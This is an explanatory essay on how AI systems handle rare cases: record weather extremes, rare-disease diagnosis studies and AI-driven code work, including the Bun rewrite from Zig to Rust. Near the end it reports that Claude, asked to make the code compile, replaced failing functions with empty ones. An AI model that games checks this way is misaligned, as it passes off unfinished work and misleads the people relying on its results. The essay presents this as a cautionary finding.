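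Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted using ECMWF's analysis, and HRES still did better on records when they scored both against that analysis. HRES also did better when they selected cases in which both models had forecast a record, a method that avoids selecting by outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in a similar way, which model did better on heat again depended on the reference.

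An average can also be informative about a record that it doesn't reach. If forecasts of 39.8 °C have been followed by 44 °C three times in ten, a new forecast of 39.8 °C can be read as a 30% chance of 44 °C. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to convert the forecasts of HRES and the three AI models into probabilities in this way. GraphCast and FuXi then gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record levels. However, the researchers fitted the conversion to the same 2020 forecasts they scored, so the result shows how much information the forecasts could offer, not how well the method would work on future records.

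### Forecasting the odds instead

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble of dozens of possible outcomes for each forecast, from which users can read off the probability of a record. That probability can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for no record. Lower scores are better. In the Thursday example, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.30 and one of 100% scores 0.70. Forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, and because days without a record count too, constantly predicting records doesn't improve a model's score.

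Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any physics-based member predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

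Like the earlier comparisons, these miss rates count only records that occurred, so a model can lower its rate by predicting records too often. Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before using it. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction to the physics-based ensemble, its miss rate fell to between 9% and 16%, level with the AI models. But the corrected ensemble also forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they happened.

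The Brier score penalises such false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, GenCast 21% better and the corrected ensemble 14% better. So the AI models were ahead, but by much less than on miss rates.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations show the same pattern, with a smaller gap. About half of the stations' heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. A grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres, so even a good forecast for the cell can miss the peak at one station.

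### Further past the record

A record broken by a tenth of a degree is barely outside a model's training data, so Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at how performance changed as the margin grew. They measured the margin in standard deviations of the local monthly extreme, which reflect how much that extreme usually varies from year to year. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record and includes every case.

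For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew with the margin above the record. Two days ahead, they scored 18–34% better at the record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations above it. Ten days ahead, their advantage rose from 2–10% to 26–46% between the same two thresholds.

This is less impressive than it sounds, since only 28 cases in the year were that far beyond the record, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and most of the AI advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable because people stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong, but it is a different skill from forecasting extreme heat that does occur.

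The cold records give better evidence that WeatherNext 2 succeeds on the events themselves. In the 203 cases that were the same distance beyond the cold record, its penalty was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

For wind, three of the four AI ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record level when forecasting two days ahead. But at ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the three still scored better, while WeatherNext 2 and the other scored about 5% worse. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse on wind throughout.

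The choice of reference data also affects these comparisons. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both of their AI models on some night-time forecasts of records. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who mainly used ERA5, found that most of their AI ensembles lost their lead at the heat record when measured against ECMWF's analysis instead, but usually regained it further out. Models tend to do best against the data they trained on, so the station measurements are especially useful, although they cover only temperature.

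### A storm stronger than any in the archive

Both October studies cover a single year, and neither shows that AI models can extrapolate without limit. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in Britain in July 2022, but a model trained on global data had many examples of it from hotter countries. The Dubai rain was a local record of the same kind. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out a limit beyond the training data.

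The deletion experiment is still the best evidence of such a limit, and averaging doesn't explain its result. All the versions of FourCastNet had the same design and training method, so averaging should have weakened their forecasts similarly, but only the version trained without strong tropical storms failed to forecast any properly. However, FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and the experiment covered only one kind of event. Repeating it with a newer ensemble model would be more informative, but would take much more computing than the original experiment, in which each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised chips.

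Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the position of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are common in the training data, whereas very strong storms are rare there, and ERA5 makes them look weaker than they were.

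Training on better examples seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecasts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, and the US National Hurricane Center has used its forecasts. A database of past cyclones can make up for examples that are scarce or inaccurate in ERA5, but it can't contain a storm stronger than any on record.

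*Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspect ensemble models will also have trouble extrapolating and are now testing them. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. This would be sensible even if AI had the better record on every past extreme, because the FourCastNet version that missed Hurricane Lee's strength gave no sign that it was wrong, and a second forecast that didn't depend on the same examples could have alerted forecasters to the error.

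## Diagnosing rare diseases: a case where AI helps most in the tail

Unlike a heat record, which has no precedent in the weather archive, a rare disease has usually been seen before and described in print, even if it is new to the doctor. A language model's training text contains a great many such descriptions, so AI should be able to help doctors a lot with rare diseases. Three studies from 2026 found that AI did far better than most of the doctors it was tested against, at least on written cases.

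### Rare for the doctor, familiar in print

A doctor who sees 10,000 patients over a career will probably never see one with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, but the medical literature pools the experience of doctors everywhere. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for case reports on each of the more than 7,000 diseases in Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases. The search took at most 100 papers per disease and still collected 267,369 cases, or nearly 40 per disease on average.

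Together, rare diseases affect 3.5% to 5.9% of people, and Chen and colleagues put the average delay before diagnosis at 4.7 years.

Little has been written about some rare diseases. Orphanet had information on treatment for only 1,021 of its diseases, about one in seven. AI may be able to identify a patient's illness but have little information to draw on when the doctor asks how to treat it.

### PULSE and 82 hormone cases

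Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases from endocrinology, the branch of medicine that deals with hormones. They sorted the cases into three tiers by how often the disease occurs: in between one in 100 and one in 10,000 people, in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and in fewer than one in 100,000.

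PULSE is built on a language model with extra medical training. The model generates eight lists of possible diagnoses and merges them into ten candidates. PULSE then searches PubMed for papers on each candidate, and the model uses a summary of the results to choose one main diagnosis and three alternatives. Because PULSE searches by disease name, the search can't recover a correct diagnosis that is missing from the ten candidates.

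| Who | First choice correct | Correct diagnosis among the four |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 57% | 79% |
| Senior specialist | 66% | 83% |
| Junior specialists | 35% | 58% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 23% | 31% |

Only one senior specialist took part, and that doctor's lead over PULSE could easily be due to chance. In the rarest tier, the junior specialists' accuracy fell to 26%. The published comparison implies that the senior specialist's was about 53%, so the rarest diseases were hard even for a doctor with long experience.

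Huang and colleagues conclude that PULSE, unlike the doctors, kept a stable accuracy across the tiers, but their evidence is weak. With each step towards rarer diseases, PULSE's odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of a correct diagnosis divided by the chance of a wrong one) fell by 22% (odds ratio 0.78), while the junior specialists' odds fell by 31% (odds ratio 0.69). The juniors' decline was statistically significant (p = 0.038) and PULSE's was not (p = 0.376), but that doesn't show that the two rates of decline differ.

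PULSE gave 82 answers, one per case, while five junior specialists gave 410, so a decline of the same steepness is easier to detect among the juniors. The 95% interval for PULSE's ratio, back-calculated from the p-values, runs from about 0.45 to 1.35. That range includes no decline, the juniors' decline, and a much steeper one. If the true slopes were identical, chance would produce a difference at least this large between the estimated slopes about seven times in ten.

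A ratio of 0.78 isn't trivial either. A system that got 65% of cases right in the most common tier would get 59% in the middle tier and 53% in the rarest. The study does support the conclusion that PULSE was much more accurate than the junior specialists overall. But PULSE's accuracy may well have fallen on rarer diseases at about the same rate as theirs, from a higher starting point.

### What the junior specialists did with the answers

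The five junior specialists first diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's output and could change their diagnoses. In the most common tier, their accuracy rose by 10 to 35 percentage points, depending on the doctor. In the rarest tier, all five ended up between 47% and 50% accuracy, however well or badly they had done alone.

According to the published ranges, the average gain was 22 to 24 points in the rarest tier and 15 to 20 points over all cases. So the gain seems to have been largest for the rarest cases, the opposite of what happened with the support agents' rarest problems. With 82 cases split across three tiers, though, the difference could be due to chance.

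PULSE also misled the doctors, probably more often than Huang and colleagues suggest when they write that doctors "rarely" switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Alone, the average junior specialist got 28 cases right and 54 wrong. With PULSE, the doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong answers, or about 22 cases each. That should have brought them to 50 correct, but they finished with about 43. Each doctor must therefore have abandoned about seven or eight correct diagnoses, although the ranges allow anything from three to 13.

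The same pattern appears in the 35 cases where PULSE's first choice was wrong. After seeing that choice, each of the five doctors was also wrong in at least 32 of them. Three more junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. They were about as accurate overall, but each got between 3 and 14 of the 35 cases right. They also rejected more of PULSE's correct answers.

Here the doctors who committed to an answer first followed the AI more closely than the second group did. This is surprising, because committing first should protect doctors' independence, which is partly why the radiologist Xiao Wenbo recommended it for reading scans. The two groups were made up of different people, so the order may not be the cause, but committing first clearly didn't prevent automation bias.

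PULSE sometimes erred by choosing a more serious diagnosis than the correct one. It mistook an inherited form of high cholesterol for the much rarer and more severe version in which both copies of the gene are faulty, and it tended to attribute high calcium to cancer when the patient had been immobile for a long time. This tendency does little harm in a collection of difficult cases, but it would do more in an ordinary clinic, where the mundane explanation is usually right.

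### RareLens, from the first visit to the prognosis

Endocrinologists already know that their patients have a hormone problem, but a family doctor first has to notice that a patient might have something rare. Chen and colleagues designed RareLens to start at that step. It gives each case to about a dozen language models, including GPT-5 at most stages, and combines their answers. A method trained on past cases to weight each answer did better than simple averages and votes.

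The researchers tested RareLens on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, alongside 23 doctors from ten hospitals. One doctor handled each case alone, and a different doctor handled the same case with RareLens. A rare case counted as a full success only if it passed five checks in a row:

1. Flagging the patient as possibly having a rare disease.
2. Listing the right disease among five candidates at the first visit.
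3. Ranking it first once test results were in.
4. Listing an appropriate treatment among five.
5. Getting at least one of three predictions about the patient's future right.

RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases, doctors using it in 10.0%, and doctors without it in 0.8% (three patients). The table shows at which step the cases dropped out. Each of the first three rows is a percentage of the cases that reached that step, and multiplying the three gives the last row.

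| Stage | RareLens alone | Doctors with RareLens | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as possibly rare | 78% | 57% | 37% |
| Right disease among five at the first visit | 67% | 57% | 19% |
| Passed all later checks | 41% | 31% | 11% |
| Full success | 21.3% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

The 0.8% makes doctors look worse than they are, because the study ended a case if the doctor couldn't name the disease at the first visit. In practice, the doctor would order tests or ask a colleague and keep working on the case.

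### Why the doctors got only part of the benefit

The doctors with RareLens fell behind at every stage, perhaps partly because they formed their own impression before choosing whether to open the system's output. A doctor who sees nothing odd about a patient has little reason to open it. Language models have similar trouble with the car wash question, where nothing prompts them to check.

Even so, assistance helped substantially. At the screening stage, doctors using RareLens correctly judged about half of the cases that another doctor got wrong alone, while 7% changed from right to wrong. Some of this difference comes from the change of doctor, so it overstates how many errors RareLens itself corrected. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors stuck to their first idea or distrusted advice that conflicted with their own judgement, but they didn't measure either. They also cite a review of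 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Some of the doctors' resistance was sensible. The published accuracy figures imply that RareLens wrongly flagged at least 15% of the patients who had no rare disease, while doctors alone wrongly flagged at most 8%. With RareLens, the doctors caught many more rare cases and raised hardly any more false alarms, so they must have rejected many of its wrong flags. The 21.3% figure doesn't count these correct rejections because it covers only patients with rare diseases.

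The doctors with RareLens made less use of the AI than the junior specialists did. The juniors closed roughly three quarters of the gap between their own accuracy and PULSE's, but also copied nearly all its mistakes. The doctors with RareLens closed less than half of the gap between their own rate of full successes and the AI's.

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Neither of those studies included patients with ordinary complaints who went through the whole diagnostic process. Microsoft's research comes a little closer because it compares very hard cases with more typical ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes the first version, which turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations.

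A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model has the full case file and gives out only what the doctor or AI system asks for. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, this model makes up a result that fits the case. Each test adds to an estimated bill.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the reasoning for consistency.

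Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. Doctors got 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Its lead was 47 points on the very hard cases and 33 points on the more typical ones. The lead was larger on the hard cases because doctors did worse on them, while the system did about equally well on both.

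However, hard cases aren't always rare. Nori and colleagues report that the journal's cases include Covid-19 pneumonia as well as a baby whose low blood sugar came from a tumour. The emergency cases also came from a different source, so the two sets differ in more than rarity.

These figures compare the AI with doctors working without it, so they don't measure how much it helps doctors. The doctors were also generalists, and 박 reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The PULSE study suggests that this matters, since the one senior specialist did at least as well as the AI.

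Doctors rarely see scurvy, but it is widely written about. The DoNews column *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) describes a case from the *Science* paper in which the patient had been falling over and bruising easily for months, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve problem, ordered a string of tests and settled on a mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an old stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. GPT-5's training text must have covered scurvy many times, but the model had difficulty recalling it, as with the Wikipedia facts that models had stored but couldn't recall.

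### Cases that somebody has already solved

A model may do well on a published case because it has already seen the answer. Doctors want it to remember diseases, but remembering one patient's case doesn't help it diagnose the next patient. Nori and colleagues checked for this by setting aside the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those, so memory of the cases doesn't explain the 2025 results. Newer models will need to be tested on newer cases. PULSE's cases came from hospital records that aren't public, so memory is an unlikely explanation there too.

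RareLens is more exposed to this objection because most of its rare cases came from published reports. On its internal test set, it listed the right disease among five at the first visit in 80% of cases. In the study with doctors, which used a separate set of cases, it did so in 67% of those it had flagged. The second set may have been harder, but the drop is also what one would expect if the models had already seen some of the published reports.

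A model could also score well partly by telling journal cases from hospital records, since most of the rare cases came from journals and many of the others came from the records of a single medical centre. Networks meant to detect pneumonia took a similar shortcut by recognising the hospital. GPT-5 did nearly as well as RareLens at screening without any training on these labels, so a shortcut learned in training can't explain much of the result. But GPT-5 could still have been helped by some cases reading like ones a doctor would choose to publish.

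Written cases are also easier to diagnose than real patients because someone has already decided which details matter. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the journal's cases as diagnostic puzzles that lead up to a confirmed answer. Microsoft's simulation improves on this by hiding most of the information until the player asks for it. But its replies are still in tidy clinical language, and a real patient may not think to mention the stomach operation.

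Models do seem to depend on how much information they have about a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a test in which 21 models received 29 standard cases in stages. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses, which doctors have to do before they have all the information. The accuracy of RareLens's first choice also rose from 66% to 88% once test results were available.

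AI has also done well on messier cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. The summary still recommends treating such models as a second opinion until they have been tested in prospective trials.

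### When nearly every patient has something common

Every patient in Microsoft's 304 journal cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO wrongly diagnoses healthy people. RareLens's internal test included patients without a rare disease, and it correctly cleared 93.5% of them. It flagged 77.8% of the patients who had one.

Suppose a group of clinics runs it on 10,000 new patients, and 1% of them have a rare disease that nobody has recognised.

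- Of the 100 patients with a rare disease, RareLens flags 78 and misses 22.
- Of the 9,900 others, it wrongly flags 6.5%, or about 644.
- That makes 722 flags, of which 78 are correct, or 11%.

In the test data, 82% of flags were correct. The system is the same in both calculations, but 27% of the test cases were rare and only 1% of the clinics' patients are. In general, if a share π of patients have a rare disease, the share of flags that are correct is

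0.778π / (0.778π + 0.065(1 − π))

and it shrinks towards zero along with π. The clinics could do worse than 11%. If RareLens wrongly flagged 15% of the other patients, the lowest rate consistent with the study of doctors, only 5% of its flags would be correct.

A flagged patient has an 11% chance of having a rare disease, about ten times the chance before the flag. That is a good reason to ask about diet and family history, but not to book a biopsy. If the clinics added a second check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 59% of the patients flagged by both would have a rare disease. Asking the same language models again wouldn't count as such a check. Running the later stages of RareLens costs about 46 cents per case, so nearly all the expense would come from the appointments and tests that follow a false alarm.

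Nobody yet knows how this affects patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on them. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues call for similar studies of their own systems. To measure false alarms, such a study would have to include the many patients who turn out to have nothing unusual and count the tests done to establish that.

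## Programming: familiar code, unfamiliar languages and work that tests can check

An AI has usually learned from far more cases of a rare disease than a doctor has seen. But a programmer who has maintained the same software for years knows it better than the AI does, because they know its quirks, many of which appear in no document a model could have learned from.

In early 2025, AI tools slowed down a group of such programmers. A year later, AI moved two very large programs from one programming language to another in days or months. The tools had improved a great deal in between, but a rewrite also has an old program and a large set of tests to define the right result, which most programming tasks lack.

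### Experts working on their own code

A randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found the slowdown. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

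The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

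and it came to +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The developers had predicted a 24% saving. After finishing the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

The difference in the raw data was larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of that reviewing produced nothing they could use.

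Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the work. During the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5 before starting. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on the rest, and more on tasks they could do from memory than on tasks for which they needed documentation. One developer who had never set up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone records a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Support agents also gained most from AI on the topics they had handled least.

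The researchers call this "moderate evidence", which may overstate its strength. They have ratings for only about half the tasks, and they warn that the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The study randomised who could use AI but not how familiar the tasks were, so the familiar tasks may also have differed in other ways.

The evidence on unwritten knowledge is weaker still, because it consists only of developers' remarks. One developer said that a line of code had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", which the model had no information about. That line is routine for the project's maintainer but absent from the training data. Becker and colleagues suspect that large, old projects contain more such knowledge, which would help explain the slowdown, but they didn't measure it.

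Simon Willison's blog post on the trial, which has the same title as the paper, quotes trial co-lead Nate Rush as saying that several causes probably contributed to the result. Rush also points out that long use of AI may worsen developers' performance without it, as it may have done for the Polish doctors, so a trial could show a larger gain even if the AI had not improved.

### Developers who would not work without AI

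METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
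| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point towards a speed-up, but their intervals include zero. The larger problem is which developers and tasks are missing. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

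Withholding a few tasks from an experiment can hide most of the gain from AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that, plus nine that take 2 hours either way. Doing all ten by hand takes 38 hours and doing them with AI takes 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the other nine take 18 hours with or without AI, and the experiment shows no saving.

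METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value the tools, but not that the tools make them faster. In 2025 they valued tools that were slowing them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

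METR's planned remedies include running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Meanwhile, other researchers have studied records of what developers produce. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of such work. If the estimates are right, no one could do that much in a day without AI. But people who build a coding agent at OpenAI aren't typical programmers, and a large change isn't necessarily useful.

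More code has also brought more problems in a broader group of 22,000 developers, according to records collected by the software company Faros AI and cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research. Individual developers were still producing more with AI in May 2026, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, still describes METR's later estimates as too unreliable to establish the current gain. Experienced developers are probably faster with today's agents even on code they know well, but there is no reliable figure for how much faster.

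### The same problems in languages that few people use

METR's developers worked mostly in widely used languages, so the models lacked knowledge of a particular project rather than of the language. A language can also be rare in the training data. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and tested five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked on each problem in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invent mainly as puzzles or jokes. Each of these languages can in principle express any program that the others can.

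For each language, the table gives the number of projects labeled with it on the code-sharing site GitHub and the best score that any model achieved with any of the five prompting methods.

| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | Ordinary code | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% |
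| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid that the computer reads in several directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

In the esoteric languages, models solved only problems from the easiest 20 of the 80, such as adding two numbers. GPT-5.4 solved nine of those 20, or 45%, in Befunge-98. The 60 problems that no model solved in any esoteric language included a shift cipher.

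Every prompt included the language's documentation, so the models weren't working from memory alone. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 rarely produced a program that ran, and models often included visible characters, which the language doesn't allow. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's programs more often ran but gave the wrong output.

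This 89-point gap overstates the effect of rarity, because esoteric languages are also designed to be awkward, and a person would find them harder than Python too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge both causes. The models' scores also don't closely follow the number of projects in each language. Sharma and Chopra group Whitespace with the scarcest languages and Befunge-98 with the better-covered ones, but by their own figures Whitespace has more projects. The models still did much worse on Whitespace than on Befunge-98.

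A rare language that resembles a common one is a fairer comparison for something like a company's in-house language. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier experiment with Pyth, which is derived from Python. Worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because much of what a model has learned about Python also applies to Pyth.

Letting models run their code helped more than giving them examples, at least in Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to solving nine when it could see the error messages and try again up to five times. Five attempts is very few for current agents, which can work for days and write their own tools. An agent might write a translator from Python to Brainfuck and then solve every problem in Python. The test gave the models no chance to do this, so its scores are a poor guide to what such an agent could achieve.

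### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, a more widely used language, rules out many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using about 64 copies of Claude at a time.

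The AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the same work. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company stood to benefit from a favorable account. However, anyone can inspect the result, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun.

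The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner and Claude spent three hours agreeing how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down. Other copies worked out when the program should release each piece of memory.
2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448 files, one by one. None of the code worked yet.
3. The Rust compiler, which checks code and turns it into a runnable program, listed about 16,000 errors with their locations. The copies of Claude divided them up and fixed them.
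4. Bun's existing tests then ran on the new version. For each failure, a copy of Claude received the error message and proposed a repair, until every test passed on all six platforms.

At each stage, two more copies of Claude reviewed the changes. They saw the new code but not the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.

The tests could check the new version because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, rather than in Zig. There were about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million individual checks. Nobody had translated Bun into Rust before, so no training data contained the mistakes this translation would produce. But Claude didn't have to anticipate them, because a failing test shows which behaviour is wrong and usually what the right result would have been. What remains is fixing a known error in Rust, which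 is a common task.

Suppose code starts with N errors, and each round of repairs fixes any given error with probability q and introduces no new ones. After k rounds, about N(1 − q)^k errors remain. If q is one half, 14 rounds reduce 16,000 errors to about one. If q is zero, all 16,000 remain however long the agents work, which is roughly what happened with Whitespace. Tests, like proof checkers in mathematics, can therefore make up for a model's frequent mistakes, but only if the model knows the language well enough to act on an error message.

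A rewrite also avoids much of the problem with unwritten knowledge. The developer in METR's trial worried that a model would remove an odd line because it had no record of why the line was there. A line-by-line translation keeps the odd line, so the model doesn't need the reason.

GitHub completed a similar project in September 2026, rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite wasn't affordable before AI agents. The project took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 of AI usage.

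GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) explains that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub led the work but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that, unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, GitHub made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout. Working in steps is slower, but it makes faults that slip past the tests easier to trace, because only a small part of the program has just changed.

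Both companies sell AI coding tools and had every reason to publicise a success. How many rewrites of this kind fail is unknown.

### What a passing test leaves unchecked

Bun's new version passed every test, and Sumner checked that nobody had skipped or deleted any. It still had at least 19 faults that the old version didn't. The team had fixed them all by July, but the new version was then available only as a preview, so more may have turned up since.

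Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust omits the equivalent check from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list, which broke a feature for updating web pages during development in some projects. Language models make the same kind of mistake on the car wash question.

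Other faults appeared only on unusual inputs. The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, and the new one crashed on it. Claude had also left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000. That is enough for most projects, but some very large ones exceeded the limit.

Developers write tests for situations they have thought of and bugs that have already occurred, so test suites, like training data, miss many rare cases. Passing every test is also weaker evidence that a program works when the AI has kept repairing the code until the tests pass. Before the repairs, the share of tests that pass gives a rough idea of how much of the program works. Afterwards, the share is 100% because the AI kept going until it was, and any remaining faults are ones the tests can't detect.

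An AI can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepted because an empty function is valid code. Sumner stopped this by instructing the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The tests would probably have caught many of the empty functions later, but not those in untested parts of the program.

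The traditional safeguard is to read all the new code, but that would use up much of the time saved. Sumner read a good deal of it and mainly checked that the reviewing copies were catching real errors. Jovanović notes that at GitHub no human read all 800,000 lines.

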